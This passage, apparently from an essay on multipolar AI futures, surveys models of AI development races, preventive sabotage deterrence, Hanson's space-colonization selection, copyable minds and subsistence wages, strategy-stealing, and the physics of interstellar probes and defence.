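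- In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds, and careful teams pay a cost and move more slowly. The risk falls only on the careless team itself, whereas in the 2013 model everybody suffers from the winner's carelessness.
- *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by firms to give away much of any extremely large profit, which makes losing less bad compared with winning. In the 2013 model, halving enmity would reduce the risk for five well-informed teams from 45% to 27%.
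- *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three sources of pressure to race: impatience, the danger that a developer imposes on others, and the prize for winning. It also reports two other results from 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms facing a common risk of disaster may race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

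Secrecy may calm a race when rivals have no agreement, but it makes an agreement to slow down harder to sustain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, fear of falling behind was among the causes of unsafe choices.

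### Sabotage, verification and speed

A race for AI can also give rivals a reason to attack preventively. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to gaining sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres as a last resort. Since every state would expect this, none would gain from seeking sole control. The threat is meant to prevent the shift in power, which is Δ in Powell's condition.

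Critics, among them the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that states could recognise the moment to strike, that sabotage would reliably stop a dispersed or well-protected project, and that the exchange would stop short of war. The bargaining models support some of these doubts. States would have reason to hide their progress and exaggerate their readiness to attack, and in these models such bluffing can lead to war. If sabotage involves only small losses, d is also lower, so smaller shifts in power would make an attack worthwhile. The proposal works best if each side can see the other's projects clearly and damage them quickly without much other harm, and it is fragile if any of these conditions fails.

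AI might also make agreements easier. Carlsmith mentioned the hope that better technology will help rivals coordinate. Reliable inspection would prevent the war in the bluffing example, because A would know B's costs. Inspection would do less against preventive war, which happens in these models even when both sides know everything. To avoid preventive war, the rising party needs a way to commit to keeping an agreement after it has become stronger, for instance by giving its rival lasting control over something the rising party cannot do without.

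If AI populations could double in days, as Bostrom suggested, power might shift before rivals had finished negotiating. Verification would therefore help most in a slow transition where rivals misjudge each other, and least in a fast one where they correctly foresee who will win. We can't yet estimate from the models which of these cases is more likely.

### More than two parties

With more power holders, there are more pairs that could come into conflict. Two power holders form one pair, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair had an independent one in 10,000 chance of going to war in a given year, at least one war would start among the hundred in about 39% of years. If the hundred held equal shares of all resources, each war would involve only 2% of the total. But if each war destroyed the same fraction of what its participants owned, the expected yearly loss would be 99 times as large as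 with two power holders.

Two rivals with the same information and enforceable promises always have a deal that both prefer to war, but with three rivals, alliances can mean that some pair gains by fighting however resources are divided. Suppose three equal power holders share all resources, and any two of them are certain to defeat the third in a war that destroys 10% of everything. A pair would gain from war unless it already owned at least 90%. The three pairs would therefore need 270% between them, but their shares add up to only 200%, because each power holder belongs to two pairs. No division is safe from all three alliances unless war would destroy at least a third of everything.

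In practice, an ally may refuse to join an attack because it could be the next victim. Third parties can also punish whoever breaks an agreement. The effect of having more power holders on the safety of peace depends on whether they are more likely to enforce each other's deals or to combine against a victim.

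## What selection models say about wasteful values

Selection models start with a mix of values and predict which will become common after many rounds of competition, whereas contest and bargaining models take each party's values as fixed and predict its behaviour. Changes in values affect how much a world with many holders of advanced AI would waste, because an agreement to limit waste works only among parties who dislike waste. If competition steadily favours parties who don't mind waste, a world that starts with many sets of values could end up with only the most wasteful ones.

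### A race for unowned stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled space settlement as an expanding wave. A seed, a probe able to build a colony, lands at an "oasis" such as a star, and the colony grows and launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so each one goes to whoever lands first. The settlers' values differ or change over time, and each colony acts on its own. Hanson also assumes that this continues for many generations.

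A colony that waits before launching has more resources to turn into seeds, but it loses time. A seed that flies farther before it stops gains ground, but it is more likely to break down or hit a grain of dust. Hanson combines these effects in the number of a colony's seeds that survive the trip:

**G = R / (C × A)**

R is the amount of resources the colony can use for seeds, C is the amount each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to arrive.

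Suppose that colonies at the front of the wave have an average of ten surviving offspring each (G = 10). One of them could launch a little earlier, or aim a little farther, and still have five. Those five would be ahead of everyone else, so their descendants would form the new front. Lineages can keep giving up survivors to get ahead as long as G is above 1, but a lineage with G below 1 dies out. At a stable leading edge, therefore, one seed per colony survives on average, whether the colony launches ten or ten trillion, and all the growth at the oases goes into replacing seeds that die between them.

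Settlers at the front can't use many resources for anything but expansion. A lineage that sets aside a tenth of its resources for art has G = 0.9, and after 100 generations it would have about 1/38,000 as many colonies at the front as a lineage that set aside nothing. Settlers would also put a lot of resources into better seeds. If the danger per light year is constant and only one plain seed in a trillion arrives, halving the danger lets one in a million arrive, so each safer seed is worth a million plain ones.

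Even so, the wave leaves large resources unused. Settlers want returns that keep up with the front, so they stay at an oasis only while it supports fast growth. They use up what yields quickly and leave what yields slowly, which may include most of a star's mass and light. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. Some oases also stay empty, because free ones get harder for seeds to find as a region fills up, and beyond some point searching isn't worthwhile. Settlers who fall behind keep their ancestors' wish to be at the front, so they hurry after it instead of settling down.

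Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and starlight. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the sun found that surrounding material intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. A colonization wave that passed long ago would fit this observation, but Hanson acknowledges that a galaxy with no colonists would too. The observation is therefore weak evidence for the model.

How much the race wastes depends partly on whether anyone uses the resources that the first wave of settlers ignores. Slower, later waves with other values could use them, and Hanson calls leaving out such waves perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis. A later wave at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half as much space in the same time, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

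### Settlers who stay behind

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) returns to the subject and describes how the settlers live. Colonies at the front have few luxuries, grow as fast as they can and ignore what happens to an oasis after the launch. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years, a modest claim for such a detailed picture.

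The later paper also describes the region behind the front differently. A colony can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources to settlers who stay behind. If a few stay at every oasis, they soon develop all of them. If they stay at only a few oases, they can send seeds to the empty ones nearby. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes far more resources than it yields, so the first settlers to stay at an oasis can keep it.

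Selection is harsh at the front of the wave of settlement, but if the front takes up the outer 1% of the wave's radius, it contains only about 3% of the volume. Any resources in the other 97% that the race to expand doesn't use up go to the settlers who stayed, and Hanson thinks their values could be fairly arbitrary. Pure "locusts", who always move on, would leave nobody behind, so they would own almost none of these resources.

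The *frontier phase* is the period when space still has unclaimed resources that someone could reach. An agreement to limit waste during this phase would have to take effect early. While the economy around Earth is still growing fast, a later and richer expedition can overtake settlers who break the agreement. Once growth slows and enough settlers with varied values are far away, nobody behind them can catch or threaten them.

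### Minds that copy themselves

Selection could also change values among people who exist as software. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered what would happen if people could run a working model of a human brain on a computer. His example is a contract lawyer who exists in this form. She agrees to be copied if she expects the copy to earn enough to find life worth living, and the copy can borrow the price of its hardware. Even if many such lawyers refuse, a few who accept can keep copying themselves until wages fall to about the lowest that any of them will work for, so income per mind falls even as total wealth rises. A large share of all contract lawyers may then be copies of one person.

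Thomas Malthus described this mechanism in 1798. The economist Bryan Caplan calls the theory a colossal failure for biological humans on Econlib, but accepts it for minds that people can copy like software. The subsistence wage of such a mind would be roughly the cost of the computer that runs it.

Settling space would only postpone the problem. The volume within reach grows with the cube of t, the time since the expansion began, so its growth rate is only 3/t. That is 10% a year after 30 years, 1% after 300 years and 0.01% after 30,000 years. If a population grows at a steady rate g, space per head peaks at t = 3/g and then falls. At 1% a year, the peak comes after 300 years. Between then and year 3,000, the volume grows 1,000-fold but the population grows about 500 billion-fold, so space per head falls to about one 500-millionth of its peak.

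If each mind needs a fixed amount of resources, the calculation rules out steady population growth at a constant standard of living. It doesn't show that anybody will keep multiplying until poverty stops them, which Hanson and Bostrom instead infer from selection in favour of the lineages that multiply most.

An economy can produce a surplus even when workers earn only subsistence wages. Suppose that N minds using one power station produce 20√N units of output, and each needs 1 unit to live. If any mind may join and take an equal share, minds keep arriving until there are 400, who produce 400 units and consume them all. If an owner controls access and pays each mind 1 unit, the owner stops hiring at 100 minds, because another would add less than the 1 unit it is paid. The 100 minds produce 200 units, and the owner keeps 100. The workers compete as harshly as before, but half of the output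 is available for whatever the owner values.

The owners could include ordinary people. In another Econlib post, Caplan says he and Hanson agree that the few remaining biological humans might stay well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to keep running. But Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* warns that human wages could fall too low to live on in the long run, when land and energy are likely to be the main constraints. People would then need property or support from someone who has it. Bostrom doubts that property would protect them indefinitely. More productive minds could seize it or influence governments to pass laws in their own favour, and the unowned resources in space would still go to whoever expands fastest.

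### Whether poor lives are bad lives

Hanson expects selection to favour minds that value life even when it is hard or short. The lawyer in his example agrees to be copied only if she expects the copies to find life worth living, so he can argue that most of the resulting lives are worth having. A software mind that can pay for its hardware need not be hungry or in pain.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later book about these minds, they work most of the time, and most of them exist for one short task and are then deleted. Caplan asks in a 2016 critique for Econlib why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, workaholics with little personal life who are content to serve. If they did, most of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behaviour would be wrong.

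Bostrom describes two worse possibilities, without claiming that either will happen. In one, minds hire specialist modules for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. Minds that keep doing these things themselves lose ground to those that don't. The result could be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings to benefit from it. In the other, the workers are conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Play and art might survive as costly signals of ability, like a peacock's tail, but Bostrom thinks auditors could replace such displays by inspecting ability directly.

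Low income is therefore a bad measure of the loss. A mind that earns little but enjoys its work may have a good life, and if only experience matters, even a rich economy has no value without consciousness. These models predict how many copies there will be and how little they will earn. They can't predict whether the copies will feel anything, because that depends on facts about consciousness that economic models don't include.

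### Copying the winning strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed strategy-stealing as a default assumption about such competition. Suppose humans hold 99% of all resources and an AI with alien goals holds 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, each should end up with an equal share, and humans keep 99% of the future. The name comes from a proof that in certain board games, the first player could use any winning strategy the second player might have, and neither argument requires anyone to watch a rival and imitate its moves.

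Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, people also care about the present. If humans invest a tenth of their resources in future influence while the AI invests everything, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment with only 1% of the resources. A small minority could also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and a majority that wants the world to survive can't credibly make the same threat.

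Wei Dai built a small game to show how caution can be a handicap. At most one of two players can win, and they value the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender and let B win. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choices, with the 60% chance now in B's favour. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

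B would press, because pressing is worth 1.8 (60% of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 1.2 to A (60% of 2). Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

Nobody presses the button, so nothing is destroyed, and no other outcome would be better for both players. In the formula for the future's value, S and D are unaffected, but Q may be lower because everything goes to the player who cares less about the other's success. A loses because it would be fairly content with B's victory. If A valued that victory at 1.7 instead of 2, it would press the button and accept a 40% chance that both lose.

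The game works because the total at stake isn't fixed. Wei Dai's opponents in the debate reply that for parties who care mainly about far-future resources, the real situation is close to dividing a fixed total, with a few exceptions. This is plausible for ordinary competition over resources, but much less so if someone can credibly threaten to destroy those resources.

Carlsmith's locusts create a different problem, since they would welcome an arms race as well as a race for space. They could arise without anyone designing them, because a party that comes to value growth or power for its own sake may gain a slight advantage, and competition could gradually push ordinary values in that direction. Carlsmith concedes that choosing locusts as the opponent is "a little cheat-sy", because some possible values will have an advantage over one's own, but real competition may never produce those values.

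Carlsmith also thinks a locust world may be less bleak than it sounds. Locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other, so they would be conscious if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence. He still favours restraints because the outcome could be very bad.

### Shulman's patient settlers

Carl Shulman, who worked with Armstrong and Bostrom on their model of AI races, argues that a civilisation with good values would lose almost nothing in a race through space. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can also expand at close to the maximum speed and put off spending resources on happy lives until they reach the most distant galaxies anyone can reach.

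Their probes need extra instructions about what to do at the end. A probe already has to carry an AI, astronomical observations and a large technical library, so the instructions might add one part in a billion to its stored data. They could be as simple as an order to obey later messages from home. Because the fuel, shielding and factories weigh much more than the data, Shulman suggests the instructions would slow the probe by about one part in a trillion.

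For probes that travel near the speed of light, the effect of such handicaps over 10 billion light years is:

| Loss of speed | Distance behind | Equivalent delay at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million light years | 100 million years |
| One part in a million | 10,000 light years | 10,000 years |
| One part in a billion | 10 light years | 10 years |
| One part in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 4 days |

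Random differences in the distances between stars would matter more than a gap of 0.01 light years. In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually leave the Eudaimonians with almost nothing. But if the two civilisations start 10 light years apart, the Locusts would have to travel 10 trillion light years to gain 10 light years on the Eudaimonians. The expansion of the universe puts galaxies more than some billions of light years away out of reach, so the race would end long before the Locusts had travelled that far.

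The same limit weakens the selection in Hanson's model. He assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one flight. If flights can cover nearly that distance, a journey of 10 billion light years takes about 10,000 generations. A lineage that diverts one part in 10,000 of its resources in each generation would still be about 37% as numerous at the front as it could have been. If seeds have to stop every 1,000 light years, the journey takes 10 million generations, and the lineage can divert only one part in 10 million each time for the same result.

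Values might also change by accident as probes copy themselves. Shulman replies that computers can compare several copies of the same data and correct errors, which makes lasting mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

He accepts that the Eudaimonians would burn resources at first, wherever this leaves them with more in the end. But they have less reason to do so as unclaimed galaxies run out. Extra speed is useless once there is nowhere left to go, so they would spare the last systems they reach and could cut back well before that. By their values, an even split of the universe without waste would be half as good as having all of it.

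### What the patient settlers need

Hanson replied that the argument holds for parties who control much of the early frontier, if they compete as hard as everyone else and start using their oases only after falling far behind. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. By then the two were close to agreement, since settlers in Hanson's 2008 paper could already leave the race and develop what they held.

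Time to think may handicap the Eudaimonians more than the weight of the instructions. If they reflect for ten years before launch, they lose as much ground as they would by travelling one part in a billion slower, which is enough for the Locusts to make up the 10 light years between the starting points. The Eudaimonians could launch first and send their conclusions later, but then they have to trust distant probes to obey.

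That trust depends on stable values, and Bostrom gives each side some support. He agrees that designers could prevent random copying errors, for instance by encrypting a replicator's control system so that almost any change destroys it. But values can also shift when minds learn, add new abilities or combine modules in new ways. Preventing all of that might require a completely static society, which he considers undesirable in itself. Probes that use a finished technology have less need to change than a society does, so stable values seem most achievable on the frontier, where Shulman's argument depends on them. They would be harder to maintain if probes had to keep adapting to clever rivals. Parties who don't care whether their successors share their values would also avoid the effort of checking.

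Patient settlers also need defence to be easier than attack. If systems are easy to take, those who stop racing and start building happy lives will lose theirs to others who keep arming, and competition will continue after the frontier closes. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could then protect worthwhile ways of life permanently. He considers a possible war in which advanced minds commit themselves permanently to alliances. Some beings with good values might be on the winning side and be safe forever, but the winning alliance would itself be a singleton.

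Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours the defender. A commenter on his talk puts the chance that it does at perhaps 80%, and estimates that leaving locusts unrestrained would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much the dispute depends on this premise.

Even with stable values and easy defence, copying the Locusts protects the Eudaimonians' share of the territory but not the resources they use up in the race for it. They have to burn as much as the Locusts do for as long as speed decides who gets the next galaxy. Suppose they keep pace and claim half of everything. If the race uses up 1% of what they claim, they can spend 49.5% of all resources on good lives. If it uses up 90%, they can spend only 5%.

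## How much a race through space could burn

Physics partly determines whether racers would use up 1% or 90% of what they claim. Fuel, dust and distance limit how much racers can gain by using more resources, and if the gain is small, even ruthless competitors have no reason to burn much. Physical calculations can set limits for machines that nobody has built yet, but they can't predict what their owners will want.

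### The price of speed

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates how fast a technologically mature group could settle the universe, assuming that it can turn any matter entirely into energy. The group makes a fraction f of its launch budget into probes and converts the rest into energy to accelerate them. Each kilogram of probe then gets the energy of (1 − f)/f kilograms of matter, and relativity determines the speed this buys:

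**v = c√(1 − f²)**

If half of the budget is fuel, the probes travel at 87% of the speed of light, c. More fuel brings them closer to c but never up to it, so the returns diminish quickly. The table shows how much later than a beam of light the probes would arrive after travelling a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

| Share of launch budget used as fuel | Speed | Arrival after light |
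|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% of c | 155 million years |
| 90% | 99.5% of c | 5 million years |
| 99% | 99.995% of c | 50,000 years |
| 99.9% | 99.99995% of c | 500 years |

From the second row on, each step multiplies the energy needed per kilogram of probe by ten and removes 99% of the remaining delay. A group without rivals would have little reason to take the last step. In a race it could matter, because the first to arrive gets the galaxy whether it leads by five million years or one year.

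Even the fastest launch would use little compared with what the group could gain, since these percentages are shares of the launch budget, not of everything the group could own. Sandberg puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at about 10²². By his formula, the mass of one sun could send some 54,000 tonnes of probes towards each of them at 96% of c. Sending the same mass of probes at the speed in the last row would take the mass of about 270 suns.

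### Brakes, dust and radiation

A probe has to stop at its destination and may have to carry the fuel for braking. With a perfect rocket that turns mass into light, a probe travelling at 87% of c must weigh 3.7 kilograms for each kilogram that arrives. At 99.5% of c, it must weigh about 20. To stop from 87% of c, a fusion rocket needs about 64,000 kilograms per kilogram delivered, and a fission rocket needs about 200 trillion. Probes might avoid carrying this fuel by braking with a magnetic sail, or by letting the expansion of the universe slow them relative to the galaxies around them.

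Dust is a serious danger for small probes. Sandberg assumes that a probe cannot survive an impact with more energy than the chemical bonds that hold it together, and uses diamond as the strongest plausible material. On this assumption, a 30-gram probe could survive hitting a 2.5-microgram grain only below about 13% of the speed of light, while a one-tonne probe could survive it at more than 99.99%. The danger from dust is therefore a reason to send heavier probes, which take more energy to launch.

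The thin gas between the stars also acts on a fast probe like a beam of radiation. At 87% of the speed of light, the gas delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre to the front of the probe, more than 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A thin rod of the same length could go faster before getting that hot, because less of it faces forward.

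Groups can send spare probes to make up for losses, but the number needed grows exponentially with distance. If half of the remaining probes fail every million light years, a group must launch about 1,000 for one to arrive after 10 million light years, and about 10³⁰ for one to arrive after 100 million. Sandberg notes that the need for spares is therefore either a mild nuisance or close to an absolute barrier, with little in between.

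### The richer group wins an open race

If two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins everything by sending the same number of probes to the same targets and using its extra resources to make them faster. Even a small lead is enough. If one group has 51% of the resources and the other 49%, and the richer group's probes travel at 99.995% of the speed of light, they reach a galaxy a billion light years away about 4,000 years before the others. An open race may therefore threaten plurality more than it threatens resources, because a slight lead at home could turn into ownership of nearly everything unclaimed.

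The poorer group has some ways to compete. It could concentrate on a few valuable targets and send fewer, faster probes, though a rival that finds out can do the same. It could also launch early and in secret, or gather resources nearby before trying to go far.

In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group has 80% of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a target 200 light years away, arriving after 240 years. The second group can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so the direct trip would take it 361 years. If it first spends about 12 years collecting material from nearby stars, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years in total. It wins if it collects for between seven and 40 years. The first group loses only because it made the mistake of not claiming the nearby stars itself.

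Sandberg concludes that the fuel for even a very fast expansion is a tiny share of what the settlers can reach. Dust and heat limit how fast a probe can travel, and extra fuel is useless beyond that limit. But nothing similar limits the number of probes, so two rivals at top speed can still compete by sending more, hoping that one arrives first or that the other side's probes fail on the way. He compares these probes to lottery tickets. If each probe adds equally to the chance of winning, the race is Tullock's raffle, in which two equal rivals together use up resources worth half the prize, if they have that much.

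Groups racing to claim the galaxy can't waste much of it at first, because they control so little of it. If a group used up a whole solar system competing for the rest of the galaxy, it would burn about one ten-billionth of the galaxy's stars. Losses become large only if the winners use up each new territory competing for the next one, so the total loss depends heavily on the number of stages in the expansion.

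### How many hops?

Wei Dai, who built the two-galaxy model, discussed this question online in 2026 with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the philosopher Toby Ord. Greenblatt guessed that rivals would burn only a small fraction of all resources, even without negotiating, because fast probes require so few. He also expected negotiation to be fairly easy, since he thinks few parties will have locust values. He said he had not looked into the physics seriously.

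Dai replied that rivals could put resources into more colony ships and escorts instead of more speed. He also questioned whether probes can cross the universe in one flight. If their useful range is, say, ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, settlers in each new region would have unclaimed targets within reach and a reason to use their resources to claim them. They would need to harvest stars quickly, which Dai suggested they might do by feeding matter into small black holes that convert it into radiation.

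Ord used to think Hanson was probably right about the waste, but after looking into the question, he puts the chance that uncoordinated settlement of the galaxy would waste most of its resources at about 30%. He points out that Hanson's papers never estimate the fraction lost. They are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, for example if racers used most of the starlight emitted during the race but left the stars themselves intact. As a rough check, a settler who captured all the light of a star like the sun for a million years would use less than a ten-millionth of the energy in the star's mass.

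Ord's other reasons are the poor returns to extra speed, the shielding that fast probes need, and the small number of hops. He thinks probes can probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, which leaves little time for selection in favour of locusts. He is less sure about travel between galaxies, and he accepts that rivals might waste a lot sending ever more spacecraft to fight over each newly settled system. Overall, he thinks nobody yet has a strong argument either way, so the 30% mostly reflects ignorance.

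A made-up example, which comes from none of these authors, shows how much the number of hops could matter. Suppose that settlers fill a sphere in N equal steps outward. At each step they burn everything they hold to reach the next shell, and they keep the last shell because nothing lies beyond it. If matter is spread evenly, the surviving fraction is

**1 − (1 − 1/N)³**

| Steps | Share of the sphere that survives |
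|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 100 | 3% |

With two hops, even the most reckless settlers keep most of the sphere, because seven-eighths of its volume lies more than halfway out from the center. If galaxies are 5 million light years apart and Dai's limit is right, a range of 50 million light years would mean about 300 hops to the edge of the reachable universe, and only 1% of the sphere would survive.

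However, the example assumes that settlers can burn everything and that doing so is worthwhile. If they burn only 1% of each inner shell, 99% of it survives even after 100 hops. Waste on the scale Dai worries about requires many hops, quick ways to harvest stars, and a contest in which additional ships keep improving the odds.

Stopping more often would be more worthwhile if probes were slow. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from a coasting probe, so one launched at half the speed of light can reach only about 4 billion light years. Stopping every billion years to launch again extends this to about 7.5 billion light years, which gives access to more than six times the volume. Stops add much less for probes travelling at nearly the speed of light. Sandberg also notes that a stop needs only enough energy to relaunch one probe and perhaps some spares, so frequent stops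 need not use up the places where probes stop.

### Spending resources too early

Settlers could also waste resources by using them too early. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should gather resources, then lie dormant until the universe cools. They call this *aestivation*, the word for an animal's summer sleep.

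The argument rests on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversible steps, but it still has to erase something whenever it corrects an error. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, that temperature will fall to a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in roughly 1.4 trillion years. The same energy will then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does now. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth could then support more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

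The full factor may be out of reach even if the argument is right. At the lowest temperature, getting rid of the heat from a single erasure would take about 10¹⁷ years. Sandberg and colleagues consider it more realistic to start at a hundred-millionth of a degree, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. Starting then would give a gain of about 300 million times.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the main premise, that a computer has to release its waste heat into the background radiation. They argue that a computer uses up *negentropy*, the amount by which a system falls short of complete disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures, and the disorder goes into the cold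 object. The universe is full of such temperature differences today, so a civilisation loses nothing by using them now instead of waiting.

They agree that waiting would help once a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every difference within it, leaving only the temperature difference between that matter and the cooling background. If the matter starts ten times as hot as the background, waiting until the background has cooled enough to make it a hundred times as hot allows about 14 times as many erasures. Their model leaves out some effects of an expanding universe, and they are unsure whether a more realistic model would still give a civilisation an incentive to wait. They also conclude that the cooling background gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, even matter that is otherwise useless.

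If racers burn 1% of all resources on fuel, the future loses 1% of its potential, whether or not waiting to use resources multiplies their value by 10³⁰. That factor matters when power holders use most of their resources too early, perhaps because they fear theft. But parties whose values are linear in resources are unlikely to be strongly tempted to do this when it would cause great damage. If waiting multiplies the value by 10³⁰, they should wait even with a 99% risk of theft. If the critics are right, even a small risk of theft is enough reason to use resources now, but little is lost by doing so. Impatient parties, and those whose values can be satisfied with few resources, could still cause enormous losses if the factor is 10³⁰.

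Dai thinks another kind of physics might make a stronger case. A black hole can absorb an amount of disorder proportional to the square of its mass. If a hundred power holders each built a black hole from an equal share of the available mass, together they could dispose of only a hundredth as much disorder as if they pooled the mass. If the value of the future depended on disposing of disorder, dividing the resources would greatly reduce that value, even if the holders never fought. They could avoid this loss by sharing one black hole, if they trusted whoever ran it.

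### After the last galaxy has an owner

Once all territory is claimed, the race for it ends, but rivals can still attack each other. Sandberg assumes that they won't, because an owner who can turn matter into energy can also destroy that matter. An invader would spend resources on the journey and find nothing worth taking. This scorched-earth deterrence uses almost no resources as long as it works.

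Threatening to burn a territory rather than surrender it doesn't deter everybody. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a civilisation that wants above all to reduce suffering, and would be glad to see the resources destroyed if their owner planned to create a great deal of it. Locusts might not mind the destruction either. The threat also has to be believed, and an owner who cares about the people living in a territory may prefer to surrender it. The same threat can also be used for extortion, as Christiano warned. Because a failed threat destroys whatever it was meant to protect, deterrence that takes few resources keeps D low in most futures but makes it very high in a few.

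Distance also gives defenders an advantage. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away. Someone there who aims a laser at the Milky Way sees targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. In those 5 million years, a habitat that changes its speed at random by one metre per second could end up more than 1,000 times the Earth-sun distance from its expected position. A missile can correct its course, but at 90% of the speed of light it arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defender only has to push it slightly off course. An invasion fleet has to brake, and its exhaust would be visible for a long time.

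These advantages depend on the defender being mature and cautious. Stars and planets move predictably, so a beam can hit anything that stays close to them. If large collectors around stars are the most efficient structures, defenders may have to give them up for scattered habitats that are safer but produce less. A group that settles somewhere new only a few years before its rival has no time to build defences, so the two may fight at close range on nearly equal terms. Even if defenders have the advantage in long-settled galaxies, there could still be a destructive fight over each new one.

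A standing defence also uses resources permanently. If it takes 10% of everything an owner produces, the loss is as great as in a race that burns 10%. The share needed depends on the number of possible attackers as well as on the defender's advantage. If holding a territory takes a fifth of the resources needed to seize it, an owner with one equal rival must put 20% of its resources into defence to be safe from an all-out attack. With four equal rivals who might combine, it needs 80%, so a modest defensive advantage can still leave a world with many owners heavily armed. If holding takes only a hundredth as much as seizing, the figures are 1% and 4%.

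Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that the expansion of the universe will isolate typical clusters of galaxies from each other after about 120 billion years, putting rivals in different clusters out of each other's reach. Rivals within one cluster will stay within reach for much longer, and anyone who waits for the universe to cool must guard their unused resources in the meantime.

Some dangers would cross any border. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter who gave defence dominance an 80% chance also thinks it about 40% likely that someone could deliberately cause vacuum decay, though this is a guess about unknown physics. If it is possible, the danger grows with the number of parties able to do it. If 100 parties each had a 0.1% chance of ever doing so, the total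 risk would be almost 10%. That loss falls under S instead of D, and preventing it would require some form of policing everywhere settlers go.

### Haste before launch

A race could do much of its damage before anyone burns a star. Engineers may learn to build the fastest possible probes before anyone has decided what the probes should do with a galaxy. A group with no rivals can take the time to decide. The reachable universe has a radius of about 15 billion light years and shrinks by roughly one light year per year, so waiting a year gives up about one five-billionth of its volume, and waiting a thousand years gives up about one five-millionth.

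If a rival has equally fast probes, a group that waits the same thousand years can lose everything, because it arrives second everywhere. Suppose that a thousand years of reflection would raise Q from 0.5 to 0.8. Racers who skip it lose three-eighths of the value they could have had, but D stays at zero and no calculation of fuel would include the loss.

Rivals do have one good reason to wait while technology is still improving. Over such distances, a slightly faster probe can arrive first even if it launches much later. But this reason disappears once probes are as fast as physics allows, and the poorer group may launch early anyway if it can do so unseen.

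Shulman suggested that probes could obey later messages from home, so launching in haste need not fix their values for good. A probe travelling at 99.995% of c reaches a galaxy a billion light years away 50,000 years after light does, so its owners could think for up to 50,000 years after launch and still get instructions there before it. For a star 100 light years away, they would have about two days. Faster probes leave less time, and at the highest speed in the speed table the owners would have 500 years for the distant galaxy. The owners must also trust the probes to tell real messages from a rival's forgeries. A group that doubts this may prefer to fix the instructions at launch, when it has had the least time to think about them.

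## War and military spending under one, two or many great powers

States are the closest historical parallel to the power holders of a multipolar future. No authority stands above them, and for centuries they have armed themselves, fought wars and made deals with each other. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether the danger of war depends on *polarity*, the number of great powers in the system. A system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and "multipolar" here has its narrower meaning of three or more. Unipolarity falls well short of a singleton, because the leading state is stronger than any other but cannot make all of them obey.

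### Why the number of powers might matter

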